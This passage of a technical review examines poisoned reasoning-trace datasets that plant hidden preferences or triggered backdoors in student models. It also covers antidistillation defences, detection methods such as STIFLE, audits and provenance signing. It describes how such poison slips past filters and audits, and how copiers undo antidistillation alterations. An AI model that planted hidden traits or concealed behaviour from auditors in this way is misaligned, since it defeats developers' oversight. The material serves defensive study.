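The answers in these experiments were also very short. After training, the students replied to a standard set of prompts in about 30 characters on average, whereas a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Draganov and colleagues did not test long traces, and it is hard to say whether longer text would help the attacker. Open-ended questions transmitted the preference much better than closed ones. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, but with moderately open-ended questions it did so less than 20% of the time. Mathematics problems are closed, which should weaken the attack, but a long solution gives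 the teacher many more choices of wording than a short answer such as "59°".

Short answers may also have made paraphrase look less effective than it could be. The paraphraser could do little with an answer like "Charlotte Bronte", which it changed to "By Charlotte Bronte". Rewriting a long trace could remove more of the teacher's wording, but it could also damage the reasoning.

### Measuring the whole dataset

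A shift too small to see in one record can be obvious in the average of many. Suppose poison raises some measurement by 0.05 standard deviations in every record. A screen that flags 5% of clean records would flag only 5.5% of poisoned ones. But the average of 10,000 records has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, so the same shift is five times the standard error. The developer still needs to know what the average should be for clean data on the same questions, because a change of subject could easily move it by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

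Wang and colleagues (2026), whose work Egan and colleagues cite, look for hidden traits in the mean of a model's internal representations across a dataset.

In a similar test, Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 poisoned and 512 clean number sequences through an untrained student and compared its average activations. The difference showed no sign of the teacher's preferred animal. Average gradients, which indicate how training on the data would change the model, pointed towards the animal in some cases, but only when the teacher had been given its preference by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The signal was clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama. When the preference came from a written instruction, the gradients showed no sign of the animal. Hadley and Gultepe also knew which animals to check for, and they doubt they would have recognised the signal otherwise.

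Other methods try to find the subset of a dataset that carries the trait. Egan and colleagues credit Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) with a way to identify such subsets in otherwise harmless data. An attacker could presumably use the same method to build a poisoned corpus by choosing ordinary records, without altering them.

To make their French backdoor stronger, Dubiński and colleagues measured how much more likely each number sequence was under the teacher than under the teacher's base model, and kept the half with the largest difference. A defender might delete that half instead, but this would require the weights of both models, and nobody appears to have tested it as a defence.

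### Finding the trait in the trained weights

STIFLE, which Egan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, examines what training does to a model's weights. The developer collects several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same suspect teacher, and trains a separate copy of one base model on each. The method assumes that the teacher's trait changes every copy in much the same way, while the skills learned vary by task.

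For each copy, the developer subtracts the base model's weights from the trained weights to get an update. Averaging the updates is not enough, because useful skills usually change the weights more than the trait does. STIFLE therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with the variation between copies:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}$$

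Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update, *S* is a matrix that describes how the updates vary around that average, and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated direction of the trait. The denominator only scales the result to length 1.

Suppose three copies change by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average update is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.005 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill. The two are uncorrelated, so applying the inverse of *S* divides each average by its variance. That gives 200 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

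Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in ten tasks, two of which used reasoning traces. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the direction from the other nine, then removed it from the model trained on that task. In every case, they could remove enough to suppress the preference while keeping task performance. When they pushed a model far in the estimated direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could push a model this way to discover a trait that nobody suspected.

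The formula always produces some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. All the experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model, and the teacher had the same written instruction in every task. The method could miss a trait that appears only after a trigger, because such a trait might not change every copy in the same way. Egan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

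A developer with a single corpus could split it by subject and treat each part as a dataset. But the proof requires at least two more datasets than shared skills, so splitting OpenThoughts3 into code, mathematics and science would allow for only one shared skill. STIFLE also repairs the student but leaves the corpus unchanged and, like consensus decoding, does not identify bad records.

### Whether data-level defence can be enough

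Forethought argues that data filtering can be part of an adequate defence. Its research note, published in January 2026, describes a company that keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, filters that data, audits the trained model, and prevents anyone from swapping in a different model. In Forethought's view, the defender then has a strong advantage, because an attacker would have to get the poison past the filter and then hide the resulting behaviour from auditors who can consult the saved data. Forethought also anticipates poison that looks innocent, and suggests extra caution with data generated partway through training, when an attacker could tailor it to the model.

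The poisoned-share finding supports this view. If an attacker must control a large part of a corpus to plant a general preference, a developer can make the attack harder by limiting how much data comes from any one source and adding data from trusted sources.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on data-level defences against sophisticated poisoning. Their best evidence is that filtering with an oracle judge left the attack nearly intact, even though the judge was given the target and the method of attack, which a real developer will almost never know. Better filters may not solve this, because nobody can yet say which features of the text carry the preference. The researchers recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

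Both positions include audits and data records, and they differ mainly on how much filtering can contribute. If filtering contributes little against hidden traits, the audits have to catch what it misses.

Draganov and colleagues audited the student models they had poisoned. They used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to question each model at length and score how much its behaviour needed attention, from 0 to 10. In a simpler audit, they asked direct questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and had a GPT-5 judge decide whether something seemed off.

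| Model | Petri score, Reagan preference | Seemed off, Reagan preference | Seemed off, triggered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 6.8 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 7.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 6.4 | 30% | 10% |

Petri's scores hardly separated most of the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions separated models with a constant preference much better, but the judge often failed to identify the preference. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of the audits of Gemma-3, and none of the audits of the other two models. Its scores may partly reflect other effects of the training. For the triggered version, direct questions worked well only on Gemma-3, and the judge did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any audit.

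These audits did not use the training data. Forethought expects that audits without data tracking will eventually be insufficient, and the results for triggered models are consistent with that. Tracking data could help even when no filter can find the trait. If an audit suggests a problem, a developer who knows which teacher wrote each training example can retrain without a suspect teacher's data, or use STIFLE to compare the datasets that teacher wrote.

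## Traces altered by the teacher's owner to hinder copying

A company that degrades its own traces wants the student to learn as little as possible from them, unlike someone who plants a hidden trait for the student to learn.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) explains why a company that sells access to a reasoning model might alter its traces. Competitors can train on the traces to copy an expensive capability cheaply, and the copies often lack the original's safety training. The company could instead hide or shorten the reasoning, but that makes the product less useful. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites a White House memorandum and a bill in the House of Representatives, both from April 2026, as signs that copying has become a national policy issue in the United States.

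The company cannot return nonsense, because its customers need correct answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that unnatural traces make the model less useful to them. A developer who never dealt with the company can still get degraded traces from a public corpus, because whoever compiled it may have queried a protected model.

### Altered sampling

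Savani and colleagues change how the teacher chooses each token. The owner doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in called a proxy. It first works out which change to the proxy's weights would most increase the proxy's errors on a set of problems. It then makes a slightly worse copy of the proxy by moving the weights a short distance *ε* in that direction. For each possible next token *v*, it compares the two models:

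$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse proxy}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

A positive value means that the worse copy favours the token. It also means, to a close approximation, that training on the token would make the proxy worse. The teacher then samples tokens in proportion to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where *τ* is the usual sampling temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one token a 60% chance and another 40%, with *τ* = 1. If *λΔ* is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the second token's chance rises to 64%.

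When the alteration is mild, a trace about saving for a wallet reads almost normally, apart from a slip ("1000 minus 95") and an odd reference to "Stingy Betty". When it is stronger, a trace about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and contains a statement that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, though the correct solution, $1,200, follows the reasoning. Training on the altered traces left the student worse than it had been before, even though the teacher was still right on about 70% of problems. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

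*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method called Product-of-Experts. It multiplies the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities, each raised to a chosen power, to suppress tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does. Those tokens probably carry much of what a student has yet to learn. On GSM8K, generation with this method took 1.64 times as long as normal, compared with 2.93 times for antidistillation sampling.

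### Rewritten reasoning

An owner can also have another model rewrite the teacher's finished trace. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, searched automatically for the most damaging rewriting instruction. The most damaging one they found was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

Both research groups used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and the same 3-billion-parameter Llama student, so their GSM8K results are roughly comparable.

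| Method | Teacher accuracy, before and after | Student accuracy, before and after | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 87% → 82% | 57% → 34% | Allouah and colleagues |
| Product-of-Experts | 87% → 82% | 57% → 39% | Allouah and colleagues |
| Rewriting | 89% → 92% | 58% → 9% | Ma and colleagues |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student's accuracy fell from about 15% to 8 or 9% under all three methods.

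Rewriting appears to improve the teacher because the rewriter, a much larger model with 120 billion parameters, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When Ma and colleagues used a teacher of the same size as the rewriter, its accuracy barely changed (93.5% to 93.3%), and the student still lost 35 points. An owner therefore cannot expect the method to raise the teacher's accuracy, but it does not seem to make the answers worse.

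It is less clear why students trained on the rewritten traces do so badly. When the teacher was told to write in the obscure style from the start, its students performed within 3% of those trained on ordinary traces. Either the vocabulary is not the main cause, or the small teacher did not follow the instruction well.

### Removing a few influential sentences

*Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes TARS, a method that deletes sentences from a finished trace. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, by measuring the teacher's attention from later sentences to each earlier one. It deletes expressions of doubt first, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", then plans and self-checks. It never deletes the problem setup or the final answer, so the teacher's answers do not change.

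Deleting more sentences harmed the student more, and deleting random sentences did much less harm. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 11.9% on MATH when 10 sentences were deleted from each trace. A student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling scored 7.9%, but that method also cut the accuracy of the teacher's traces from 56% to 36%. TARS had no useful effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, or on a small Llama student whose MATH score was already very low.

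*Protecting the Trace* (ICML 2026) takes a similar approach. Its method, TraceGuard, alters the sentences that matter most to the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished writing. The paper calls the method black-box and contrasts it with defences that need heavy fine-tuning or a proxy student. Like *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the paper treats the problem as a game in which the owner moves first.

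### The detectability game

In the version in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the owner chooses how to alter the traces, and the developer then chooses the best way to train on them. The developer may filter the traces, ask the same question again or use a different student. The owner wants the student's errors to stay high even after the developer's best response:

$$\max_{D \in B}\ \min_{A \in F}\ \text{expected loss of } A(D)$$

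Here *D* is the set of altered traces, *A* is a training procedure and *F* is the set of procedures available to the developer. *B* contains only the alterations that are hard enough to detect. Without that limit, the most damaging alteration could be obvious nonsense, which the developer would throw away.

The experimenters measured detectability by comparing altered traces with the originals on perplexity, vocabulary, meaning and length. They also had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rate the traces from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results on MATH.

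| Method and strength | Perplexity relative to original | Vocabulary distance from original | Judge's rating | Teacher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | – | 4.62 | 54.7% |
| Antidistillation sampling, mild | 1.02 | 0.23 | 4.44 | 53.8% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 1.02 | 0.65 | 2.97 | 40.2% |
| TARS, 5 sentences | 1.24 | 0.03 | 4.34 | 54.7% |
| TARS, 10 sentences | 1.46 | 0.13 | 4.05 | 54.7% |
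| TARS, 30 sentences | 2.75 | 0.33 | 2.56 | 54.7% |

Deleting more sentences hurts the student more, but it also makes the alteration easier to detect. TARS looks better than antidistillation sampling mainly on measures of vocabulary and meaning, which a developer could compute only with the original trace. It has no clear advantage on perplexity or a judge's rating, which don't require the original.

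The paper also proves a limit on how much the altered traces can differ from clean ones. The limit is *k* × *m* × ln(1/*γ*) nats, where *k* is the number of deleted passages, *m* is the number of earlier tokens the model uses, and *γ* is the smallest probability it gives any token. With 10 deletions, 1,000 tokens of context and a smallest probability of one in 100,000, the limit is about 115,000 nats. An average difference of only 10 nats would give odds of about 22,000 to 1 that a trace was altered, so the limit is far too loose to assure an owner that nobody will notice the changes.

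The tests of how a developer might respond are more informative. The simulated developer asked each question four times and kept the longest correct trace. This raised the student's score from 7.9% to 11.0% against antidistillation sampling but made no difference against TARS. Choosing the shortest acceptable trace and removing repetition raised the score against antidistillation sampling to 10.5%. These results come from one training run per condition and cover only a few of the responses the game allows.

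### Which screens would notice

Screening for repetition can detect strong antidistillation sampling. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, 59.5% of the traces produced with this method were degenerate, meaning that they repeated one token many times in a row or consisted mostly of repeated phrases, compared with 1.0% of unaltered traces. A screen for degenerate traces would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 60, better than almost any screen for poison. The same test flagged 0.7% of the TARS traces, so it would do no better than random deletion against that method.

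Perplexity is more useful here than for woven-in content, because the alteration affects much of the trace instead of a short passage. Ma and colleagues measured it on 150 MATH traces per method. Unaltered traces averaged 2.33 (standard deviation 0.4), and rewritten ones averaged 3.79 (standard deviation 1.1). The increase is more than three times the standard deviation of unaltered traces, though they call it modest. The next table assumes the values are normally distributed and sets each cutoff to flag 5% of unaltered traces. It includes DOGe, an earlier defence that retrains the teacher's last layer, and ratings from a Gemini judge.

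| Traces | Flagged for high perplexity | Flagged for low perplexity | Judge's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5% | 5% | 4.01 |
| Rewritten | 77% | 3% | 3.83 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 20% | 21% | 2.71 |
| DOGe | 0% | 80% | 2.40 |

DOGe's traces have low perplexity because they repeat themselves. A developer who checked only for high perplexity would miss them all, though a judge would probably notice them. A check for high perplexity would catch rewritten traces, but a judge would probably miss them, since the judge rated them almost as highly as the originals. However, Allouah and colleagues found a significant loss of quality in them, so a judge with different instructions might notice them too.

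All these comparisons need unaltered traces to set the cutoff, and a company that protects its model will not supply any. A developer could use traces from an open teacher on the same questions, but ordinary differences in style between two teachers might also change perplexity by this much.

No one seems to have published a test of step scores on degraded traces. A process reward model should give low scores to nonsense, but it would probably pass a rewritten trace whose steps are still valid. TARS might sometimes create invalid steps by accident. For example, if a trace contains 17 × 6 = 112, then "Wait, I made a mistake", then the corrected result of 102, deleting the middle sentence leaves two contradictory results.

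### Trial training

The most direct test is to train one copy of a small student on a sample of the traces and another on a trusted teacher's traces for the same questions, then compare the two on new problems. This test suits degraded traces because an owner is likely to alter everything its model returns, so a sample should show the problem.

Ma and colleagues used the same test to find their most damaging instruction. For each candidate, they trained three small models on 100 rewritten traces and measured the loss of accuracy on 100 other problems. The instruction they selected also harmed larger students and students from other model families, which suggests that a developer would often see the damage in a small trial model too.

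A trial this small can detect only large losses. With 100 test problems and scores near 50%, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A 50-point drop would be obvious, but it would take about 800 problems for a 5-point drop to reach two standard errors. The trial student must also be able to learn the task. The small Llama student in the TARS experiments already scored so low on MATH that the altered traces could hardly lower its score.

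If no trusted teacher is available, the developer can compare a student trained on the traces with one trained only on final answers. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 58% on GSM8K with ordinary traces, 9% with rewritten traces and 5% with answers only. If the traces improve little on answers alone, the developer has little reason to keep them, whether or not anyone degraded them on purpose.

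Allouah and colleagues turned trial training into a score for each trace. During training, their student estimates how much a small step on a trace would reduce its errors on a separate set of problems. It then weights the traces in each batch by

$$\text{weight} \propto e^{\eta v}$$

where *v* is the estimated value and *η* controls how selective the student is. With *η* = 0.5, a trace with a value of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a value of −2. One low-value trace consisted mostly of the word "raiding".

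Weighting the traces recovered much of the accuracy lost to the defences. Against antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, the student's accuracy rose from 34% to 52%, compared with 57% on unaltered traces. Against Product-of-Experts, it rose from 39% to 49%. Simple filtering also helped, but much less. Weighting works best when a teacher's traces vary in quality, because it cannot restore information missing from all of them. Ma and colleagues instead gave more weight to the informative steps within a rewritten trace, which made the student worse.

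*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these defences fail once the copier continues training with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises problems and is rewarded for good answers. A developer who plans such a stage should include it in the trial, because a trial without it may overstate the damage from altered traces.

Trial training is a poor test for poison, because a poisoned student can still do well on benchmarks.

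### Honest summaries of hidden reasoning

Some companies keep the full reasoning private and give customers a summary. If the company discloses this, the summary is altered but not deceptive. It may still be worse for the customer than the full reasoning, since *Hiding in Plain Sight* warns that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out important steps.

Allouah and colleagues trained the Llama student on reasoning returned by three commercial models, and they treat this reasoning as summaries. The student scored 52% to 55% on GSM8K, compared with 3% when it trained on questions and answers alone. On MATH, it scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11%. Training on full traces from the open 7-billion-parameter teacher had given 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, so a summary from a stronger model can be about as useful for training as complete reasoning from a weaker one.

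*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method whose output is something between a summary and a degraded trace. It keeps as much of the information as possible but removes self-talk, which fills many traces and conveys little reasoning. A human reader loses little, and Ma and colleagues say that the effect on student models is limited. Presenting the result as the model's original reasoning would still be misleading, and a reader could not tell from the text alone whether the company had disclosed the change.

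How useful an honest summary is to a developer depends on what the student is supposed to learn. Trial training can show whether summaries teach the student to solve problems. Summaries are less suitable for teaching it to notice and correct its own mistakes, because they may leave out the mistakes the teacher made.

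## Provenance records for reasoning data

The text of a trace does not show who uploaded it, which model wrote it or whether someone edited it last week. These facts belong to its provenance, the history of where a record came from and what has happened to it since. A provenance record documents that history. For a reasoning corpus, a complete one would support four claims:

1. Who published the data.
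2. Which model generated the traces, and with which prompts and settings.
3. What people or programs did to the traces afterwards, such as filtering, shortening or rewriting them.
4. Whether anyone has changed the data since its release.

A developer can screen by provenance without knowing what the poison looks like, so a smoothly blended advertisement is no harder to handle than a crude one. But some provenance claims are much easier to check than others. Cryptography can show who signed a file and whether it has changed, but a developer usually has to trust the publisher about which teacher model produced the traces and how they were later processed.

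### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 64-character code, whether the file holds one word or a million traces. The same contents always give the same code, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so a developer can treat files with matching codes as identical.

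A hash is only useful if an attacker cannot replace it. Anyone who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The publisher signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

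Suppose a publisher signs a corpus of 100,000 records at release. A year later, someone who runs a mirror site changes a single chemistry trace to credit *The Organic Chemist*. A developer who downloads the mirror's copy first checks the signature, which is still valid for the original hash, and then recalculates the hash of the downloaded file. The two hashes differ, so the check fails. *model-signing 1.1.1*, a software package for signing AI models, follows the same two steps.

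The failed check does not show which trace changed, or whether the change was malicious. Sorting the rows or converting the file to another format would also change the hash. Hashing each record separately shows which records changed. If someone republished s1K with the ten textbook traces in it, a developer who compared each record's hash with the original would find exactly those ten, which is far more accurate than any screen that reads the text.

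An attacker could get around the comparison by making harmless edits to every trace, or by claiming to have generated new ones with a better teacher. None of the hashes would then match, and the developer would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

### What a passing check proves

A passing signature check proves that the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it. It does not detect tampering before then.

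| What happened | Check against the publisher's key |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a trace on a mirror site after release | Fails |
| An attacker signs an altered copy with their own key | Fails |
| An employee adds poison before the publisher signs | Passes |
| An honest publisher uses a compromised teacher | Passes |
| The publisher lies about which teacher wrote the traces | Passes |
| A thief signs an altered copy with the publisher's stolen key | Passes |

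The developer also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can put a valid signature on a poisoned copy, and software that accepts any valid signature would let it through. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore introduces a signing tool that requires the person checking a file to state the identity they expect. Sigstore, a service, ties signatures to online accounts and records each signing in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. A publisher who watches the log could notice a signature that someone else made in their name.

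*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracking the origin of media, describes using a dataset's hash to verify that no poisoning attack has modified the dataset. This check can detect only changes made after the hash was calculated.

### What repositories record and scan

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, made by the consortium MLCommons. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata and that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed it.

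That figure is a poor guide to how many publishers document their teacher models. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires fields such as name, description, licence, creator and publication date, but not the model that generated the data. Hashes are "strongly recommended" for datasets with version numbers. A repository can also fill in the metadata from an existing description, in which case the metadata only repeats what the uploader wrote. The specification's opening example labels two 32-character codes as SHA-256 hashes, which should be 64 characters long, so any check against them would fail.

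Version 1.1, which MLCommons published in January 2026, has optional fields for naming the dataset from which a corpus derives, the process that produced a file, and the person or program responsible for each value. A reasoning corpus could use these fields to record which teacher wrote each trace, which would be useful in a corpus such as OpenMathReasoning, where two teachers wrote the solutions.

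Builders of well-known reasoning corpora publish some of this information in papers. The OpenThoughts3 and OpenMathReasoning papers name the teachers, give the number of answers generated for each question, and describe the filtering. But a paper describes the corpus its builders released, and without their hash or signature, a developer cannot tell whether a copy uploaded by someone else matches it.

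Signing tools are further along for models than for datasets. When Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of an open-source library for signing models, it listed signing datasets as a future goal. A signature format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, can already cover model weights and datasets together, with one signature over a list of all their hashes.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, and its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* says that valid signatures get a "Verified" badge. Its *Pickle Scanning* explains that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Hugging Face says it also scans uploads for known malware, for malicious code in a Python file format called pickle, and for leaked passwords and keys. A trace that recommends an invented textbook would pass all of these scans because it is ordinary text.

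### Government guidance and disclosure rules

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). They recommend signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and keeping an append-only log of changes. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the data.

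The agencies also describe an attack on datasets that consist of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change their content for as little as $60. Reasoning corpora are less exposed because they usually contain the text itself. But a training script that always downloads the latest version of a corpus has a similar weakness, which a developer can remove by pinning the version and checking its hash.

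The agencies suggest requiring suppliers of outside data to certify that it contains no known compromised data. A publisher whose teacher model was compromised could still sign such a certificate in good faith.

In the European Union, companies that release general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on synthetic data, including data for distillation. A company must name any model on the market that it used to generate this data, but does not have to give prompts or settings. It reports public datasets in a different section, even when a model wrote them. A company that trained on a downloaded reasoning corpus might therefore name the corpus, or describe it only in general terms, without naming the teacher model.

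Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office began enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026. Compliance had been poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

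They graded the five documents section by section. For synthetic and other data, three scored 100% on transparency, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60% and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 9%. Hugging Face lost marks partly because it put the names of the generating models in the wrong field.

California's rule requires less detail about synthetic data. A developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation, but not which model generated the data. Goodwin's law-firm alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures identify no specific datasets.

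Both rules apply to those who release models or AI systems, so someone who only uploads a reasoning corpus need not disclose anything under them. The rules may help people investigate a finished model, but they do little for a developer deciding whether to download a corpus.

### Querying the teacher again

The developer can test the publisher's claim about the teacher by sending a sample of questions from the corpus to the named model, with the recorded prompt and settings, and comparing the new traces with the published ones.

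Two traces from the same model for the same question will differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The developer therefore has to compare the two sets of traces as a whole, for example by length, wording or the share of correct answers. Suppose the published traces for 100 questions average 5,000 tokens and the new ones average 8,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000 in each group. The difference of 3,000 is about seven times its standard error of 424, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The publisher may have lied about the teacher or recorded the wrong settings by mistake.

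If the teacher's weights are public, the developer can instead replay each published trace through the model and check whether the recorded settings would have allowed every token. For example, top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting, keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and samples only from those. An unedited trace should contain no tokens outside this set, except in rare borderline cases caused by small numerical differences between machines.

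An edited trace might well contain one. If an attacker inserts 100 tokens and each has a 3% chance of being outside the permitted set, the chance that at least one of them is outside it is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

The 3% is an assumption, but the name of an invented textbook could easily include such a token. Replaying the whole corpus takes about as much computing as scoring its perplexity. But the replay requires the exact prompt and settings, and an attacker who runs the same teacher could write the message using only permitted tokens.

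Regenerating the traces gives no protection if the developer uses the same compromised teacher, because the new traces will contain the same poison. A model's name doesn't rule this out, since anyone can upload altered weights under a familiar name. The provenance record should include a hash of the weights, and the developer should get the model from its original maker. With a commercial teacher, the developer has no weights to check, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model since the model generated the traces.

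### Why a random sample misses rare poison

Re-generating a sample works best when the problem affects the whole corpus, as a false teacher name or a degraded set of traces would. It works badly when an attacker has altered a few records. If a share *p* of the corpus is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains no poison is approximately

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of records are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains no poisoned records 37% of the time. The next table gives the figures for a corpus of 100,000 records. Its last row uses the number of poisoned records that, according to Souly and colleagues' formula, gives 50% attack success in a corpus of this size.

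| Poisoned records | Chance that a sample of 100 contains none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 37% | about 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90% | about 2,950 |
| 20 (0.02%) | 98% | about 13,900 |

The developer also has to recognise any poisoned traces in the sample. If 1% of traces are poisoned and the comparison exposes only 40% of those, a developer who samples 100 traces has a 67% chance of detecting no poisoned traces.

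A developer could regenerate every trace. For 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each, this would take a billion tokens and cost $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. But the developer might as well then train on the new traces instead of the downloaded ones.

### Corpora built from other corpora

When one corpus includes another, a signature on the combined file covers only part of the records' history. If the OpenThoughts2-1M release were signed, a developer could confirm that its records from OpenR1-Math had not changed since the signing. To check that those records matched OpenR1-Math when they were added, the developer would also need to know which version was downloaded, its hash, and which records came from it.

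How much a developer can verify depends on what the builders did to the imported records. If they only removed or reordered records, the hash of each remaining record still matches the source. If they shortened or paraphrased the traces, none of the hashes match. The developer could rerun the shortening program and compare the output, but a paraphrasing model may word the traces differently each time. A signed log with hashes of each step's input and output would at least show who is responsible for each step.

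Provenance records often have gaps. A corpus may cite a source that its owner has deleted, or one with no record of where its own data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions using a model to reconstruct missing provenance, but warns that the model could fabricate a plausible history.

### Removing a source after someone finds poison

Provenance becomes much more useful once a screen, an audit or an outside report has exposed even one poisoned record. The developer can look up where that record came from and remove everything from the same source, including poison that no screen can detect.

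Suppose the example corpus of 100,000 records combines five sources of equal size, and one contributor to one of those sources supplied 2,000 records, including all 1,000 poisoned ones. The table compares removing the whole source with removing only that contributor's records. It also includes the screen from the earlier example, which has a 40% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| What the developer removes | Poisoned records left | Clean records removed | Likelihood ratio |
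|---|---|---|---|
| Records the screen flags | 600 | 4,950 | 8 |
| The whole source | 0 | 19,000 | 5.2 |
| The contributor's records | 0 | 1,000 | 99 |

Removing the whole source has a lower likelihood ratio than the screen, but it leaves no poison behind. If an attack needs only a few dozen records, removing all the poison matters more than keeping the 19,000 clean records. Knowing who contributed each record makes it possible to keep most of those clean records.

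Provenance records can also help identify the bad source even when the screen is weak. The screen in the table would flag 450 of the contributor's 2,000 records, or 22.5%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. That gap is far easier to notice than the 0.35-point rise across the whole corpus. An attacker could avoid standing out by spreading the poison over many accounts.

If nobody recorded where each trace came from, the developer can search the corpus for exact copies of the bad source's records. Removing every trace that answers one of the source's questions would also catch reworded copies, but it would discard clean traces that other teachers wrote for the same questions.

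Cleaning the corpus does not repair models that have already trained on it. Further training on clean data may not remove the behaviour a model learned from a bad source, so it is safer to retrain from a version saved before the model trained on that source. To do this, the developer has to know which models trained on which data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that link a model's hash to the identifiers, versions and hashes of its training datasets.

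Outsiders may want the same information without seeing private data. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a cryptographic proof that links a model to an authorised dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. The proof does not help if the authorised dataset contains undetected poison.

A poisoned student may also have been the teacher for another corpus. Its traces would not match anything in the original poisoned dataset, so searching for copies would not find them. The developer would have to follow the records from the poisoned dataset to the models trained on it, and from those models to every dataset they generated.

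## Watermarks and fingerprints that show which model wrote a trace

A provenance record can name the teacher, but a developer usually has to take the publisher's word for it. The developer may be able to check the claim by looking for a watermark or fingerprint in the text. A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's owner deliberately adds to its text. A fingerprint is a natural regularity that identifies the model, such as a habit of using certain phrases.

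Researchers use these signals to answer three questions:

1. Did model M write this text?
2. Which of several models wrote it?
3. Did someone train this student on M's text?

A developer screening a corpus can ask which model wrote each trace. Whether a finished student model was trained on a particular model's text mostly interests that model's owner, who may want to prove that a competitor copied it.

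### A watermark made of favoured words

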